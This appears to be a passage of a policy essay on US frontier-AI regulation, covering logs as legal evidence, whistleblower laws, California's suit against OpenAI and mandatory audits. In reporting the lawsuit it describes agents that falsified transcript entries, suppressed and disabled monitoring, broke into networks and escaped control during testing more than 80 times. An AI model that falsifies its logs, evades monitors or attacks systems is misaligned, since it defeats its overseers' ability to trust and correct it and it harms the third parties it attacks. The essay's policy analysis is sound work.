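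The White House has relied on requests and promises. In June 2026 it issued an executive order asking for early access to models, as FedScoop notes in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the obvious body to test the models, but Congress has never formally authorised it. A draft bill from the same month would authorise the center and allow it $100 million a year. Government tests can lead a lab to fix a fault before release even if the results stay private, but customers and courts then learn nothing from them.

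Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it directly, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). OpenAI presented its November pilot with outside assessors as a way to meet the accord. Such promises can still gain legal force indirectly, because a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers.

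### How records become evidence

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including logs that no outsider has seen. Under Section 1271 of California's Evidence Code, a court can admit a log as a business record if the business made it in the regular course of its work, at or near the time of the event, and a qualified witness explains how it was made. The log's sources and the way it was made must also suggest that it is trustworthy.

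Transcripts that a system saves automatically for every run should do well on the first two points but may do worse on the last. About 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts contained small entries that agents had falsified, and a defence lawyer would certainly ask what else the agents had changed. Append-only storage and hash chains would help to answer that. But if investigators reconstructed times weeks later, an expert would probably have to defend their method in court.

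Employees are another source of evidence. The California and Illinois laws, unlike New York's, protect staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Neither law lists outside assessors or the auditors that Illinois will require among these recipients. An engineer who tells an auditor that the monitor was off for a week may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general. Illinois has also extended its general whistleblower law to good-faith reports of violations of the Act, which may reduce the problem.

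Regulators can gather records before they accuse anyone. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. An inquiry isn't a finding that any of them broke the law.

A coalition of state attorneys general has also pressed OpenAI for information. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition says OpenAI "released" an experimental model that then broke into several networks. The main model was actually an unreleased one that OpenAI was testing, and many legal duties depend on whether a lab has released a model.

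### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after serving it with an investigative subpoena in October. He is suing under two general laws. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other concerns public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

OpenAI has published an account of how its agents attacked Hugging Face, and outside investigators confirmed much of it. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI said in October that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

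No court has yet tested the conclusions Bonta draws from these facts. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that it was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to OpenAI's published reports and strengthened safeguards.

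IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents aren't confirmed attacks on other companies. No court had ruled on any of the claims when the case was filed.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation, and OpenAI might also have to give up profits. For other labs, the state's most important request is probably for a court order. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to implement monitoring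 systems and secure its test environments, which no state statute does directly.

The case also shows labs that their own records and disclosures can be used against them. Bonta can cite 80 incidents because OpenAI looked for them and reported them. A lab that searched less would have less to hand over. Courts and legislators could reduce the incentive to search less by lowering penalties for labs that disclose incidents promptly and raising them for labs with missing logs.

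### Should audits be mandatory?

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from disclosure to independent verification. Under a disclosure law, the state mostly reads what the lab has written about itself. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague alignment. The result depends on the principles chosen, but the main criticism is fair, because California must take most of a lab's statements on trust until something goes wrong.

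A lab that expects a bad result also can't cancel a mandatory audit. And every large lab has to answer the same questions, whereas under a voluntary system only the careful labs volunteer.

There may not be enough good auditors. Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI has no agreed standards yet. Labs also choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement that has long raised doubts about independence in financial auditing. A state register of auditors like the one in AB 1405 would help, as would letting the state choose the auditor.

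A more serious danger is that the lab writes its own framework, so an auditor could confirm that it complies with a plan that would never catch a rogue agent. Illinois reduces this risk by asking for a detailed assessment of internal controls. A good auditor could use that assessment to test the monitors with planted cases, but a weak one could just interview a couple of managers and describe the organisation chart, without testing the monitors.

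Labs could also have to repeat paperwork to comply with several sets of rules. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three use the same core template. The duplication looks manageable for now, but it would get worse if other states wrote their own audit rules.

Cost is a weaker objection for the companies that the law covers. The low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a moderate audit is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the revenue of a lab above the $500 million threshold. The Illinois law has a flaw, however, because a lab that skips its first audit risks a fine of at most $1 million, about what a moderate audit would have cost.
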